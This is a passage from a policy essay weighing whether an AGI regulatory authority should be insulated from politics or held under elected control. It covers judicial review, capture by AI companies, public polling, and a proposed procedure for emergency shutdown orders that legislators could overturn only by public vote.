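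This argument allows for some outside oversight. Courts could review the authority's decisions, legislators could question its officials in private, and the law could allow dismissal for misconduct. In Europe's courts, allowing dismissal for misconduct has been associated with greater independence.

### The best case for elected control

An AGI authority could hold far more power than a central bank. If it decides which companies may develop the most capable systems, how much computing power the army gets and how people without jobs are paid, it is doing much of what voters elect a government to do. Those decisions have no technical answer, and people who lose out might have nowhere else to turn. Greeks could at least replace the government that accepted the loan conditions, whereas citizens governed by a fully insulated AGI authority might have to wait out a 14-year term.

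Insulating a regulator from politics could also give AI companies more influence over it. A regulator that depends on these companies for information, and often for recruits, needs outside pressure to resist them. Ministers and legislators can provide that pressure, and shielding the regulator from them would leave the companies as the strongest influence on it. Judges captured some judicial councils even though they had far less money than AI companies have.

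The polls moderately support the case for elected control. When people must choose whether the government or companies should have the final say, those in both parties prefer the government. But Americans also distrust both parties on AI, and Spaniards and Greeks distrusted their elected parliaments during the debt crisis. The argument for elected control is therefore stronger as a claim about who has the right to decide than as a prediction about trust.

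The two cases conflict more over urgent decisions to block or shut down a system than over distribution and testing. An authority might be sure of the danger while the president thinks that stopping would give China a lead. One design would let the authority stop the system at once and let elected politicians reverse the order only in public, with a recorded vote and written reasons. Voters would then know whom to blame for either decision, and officials could report the danger without making the final decision on whether to accept it. However, this design would delay restarting a useful system, and a legislature may not understand the evidence well enough to vote on it.
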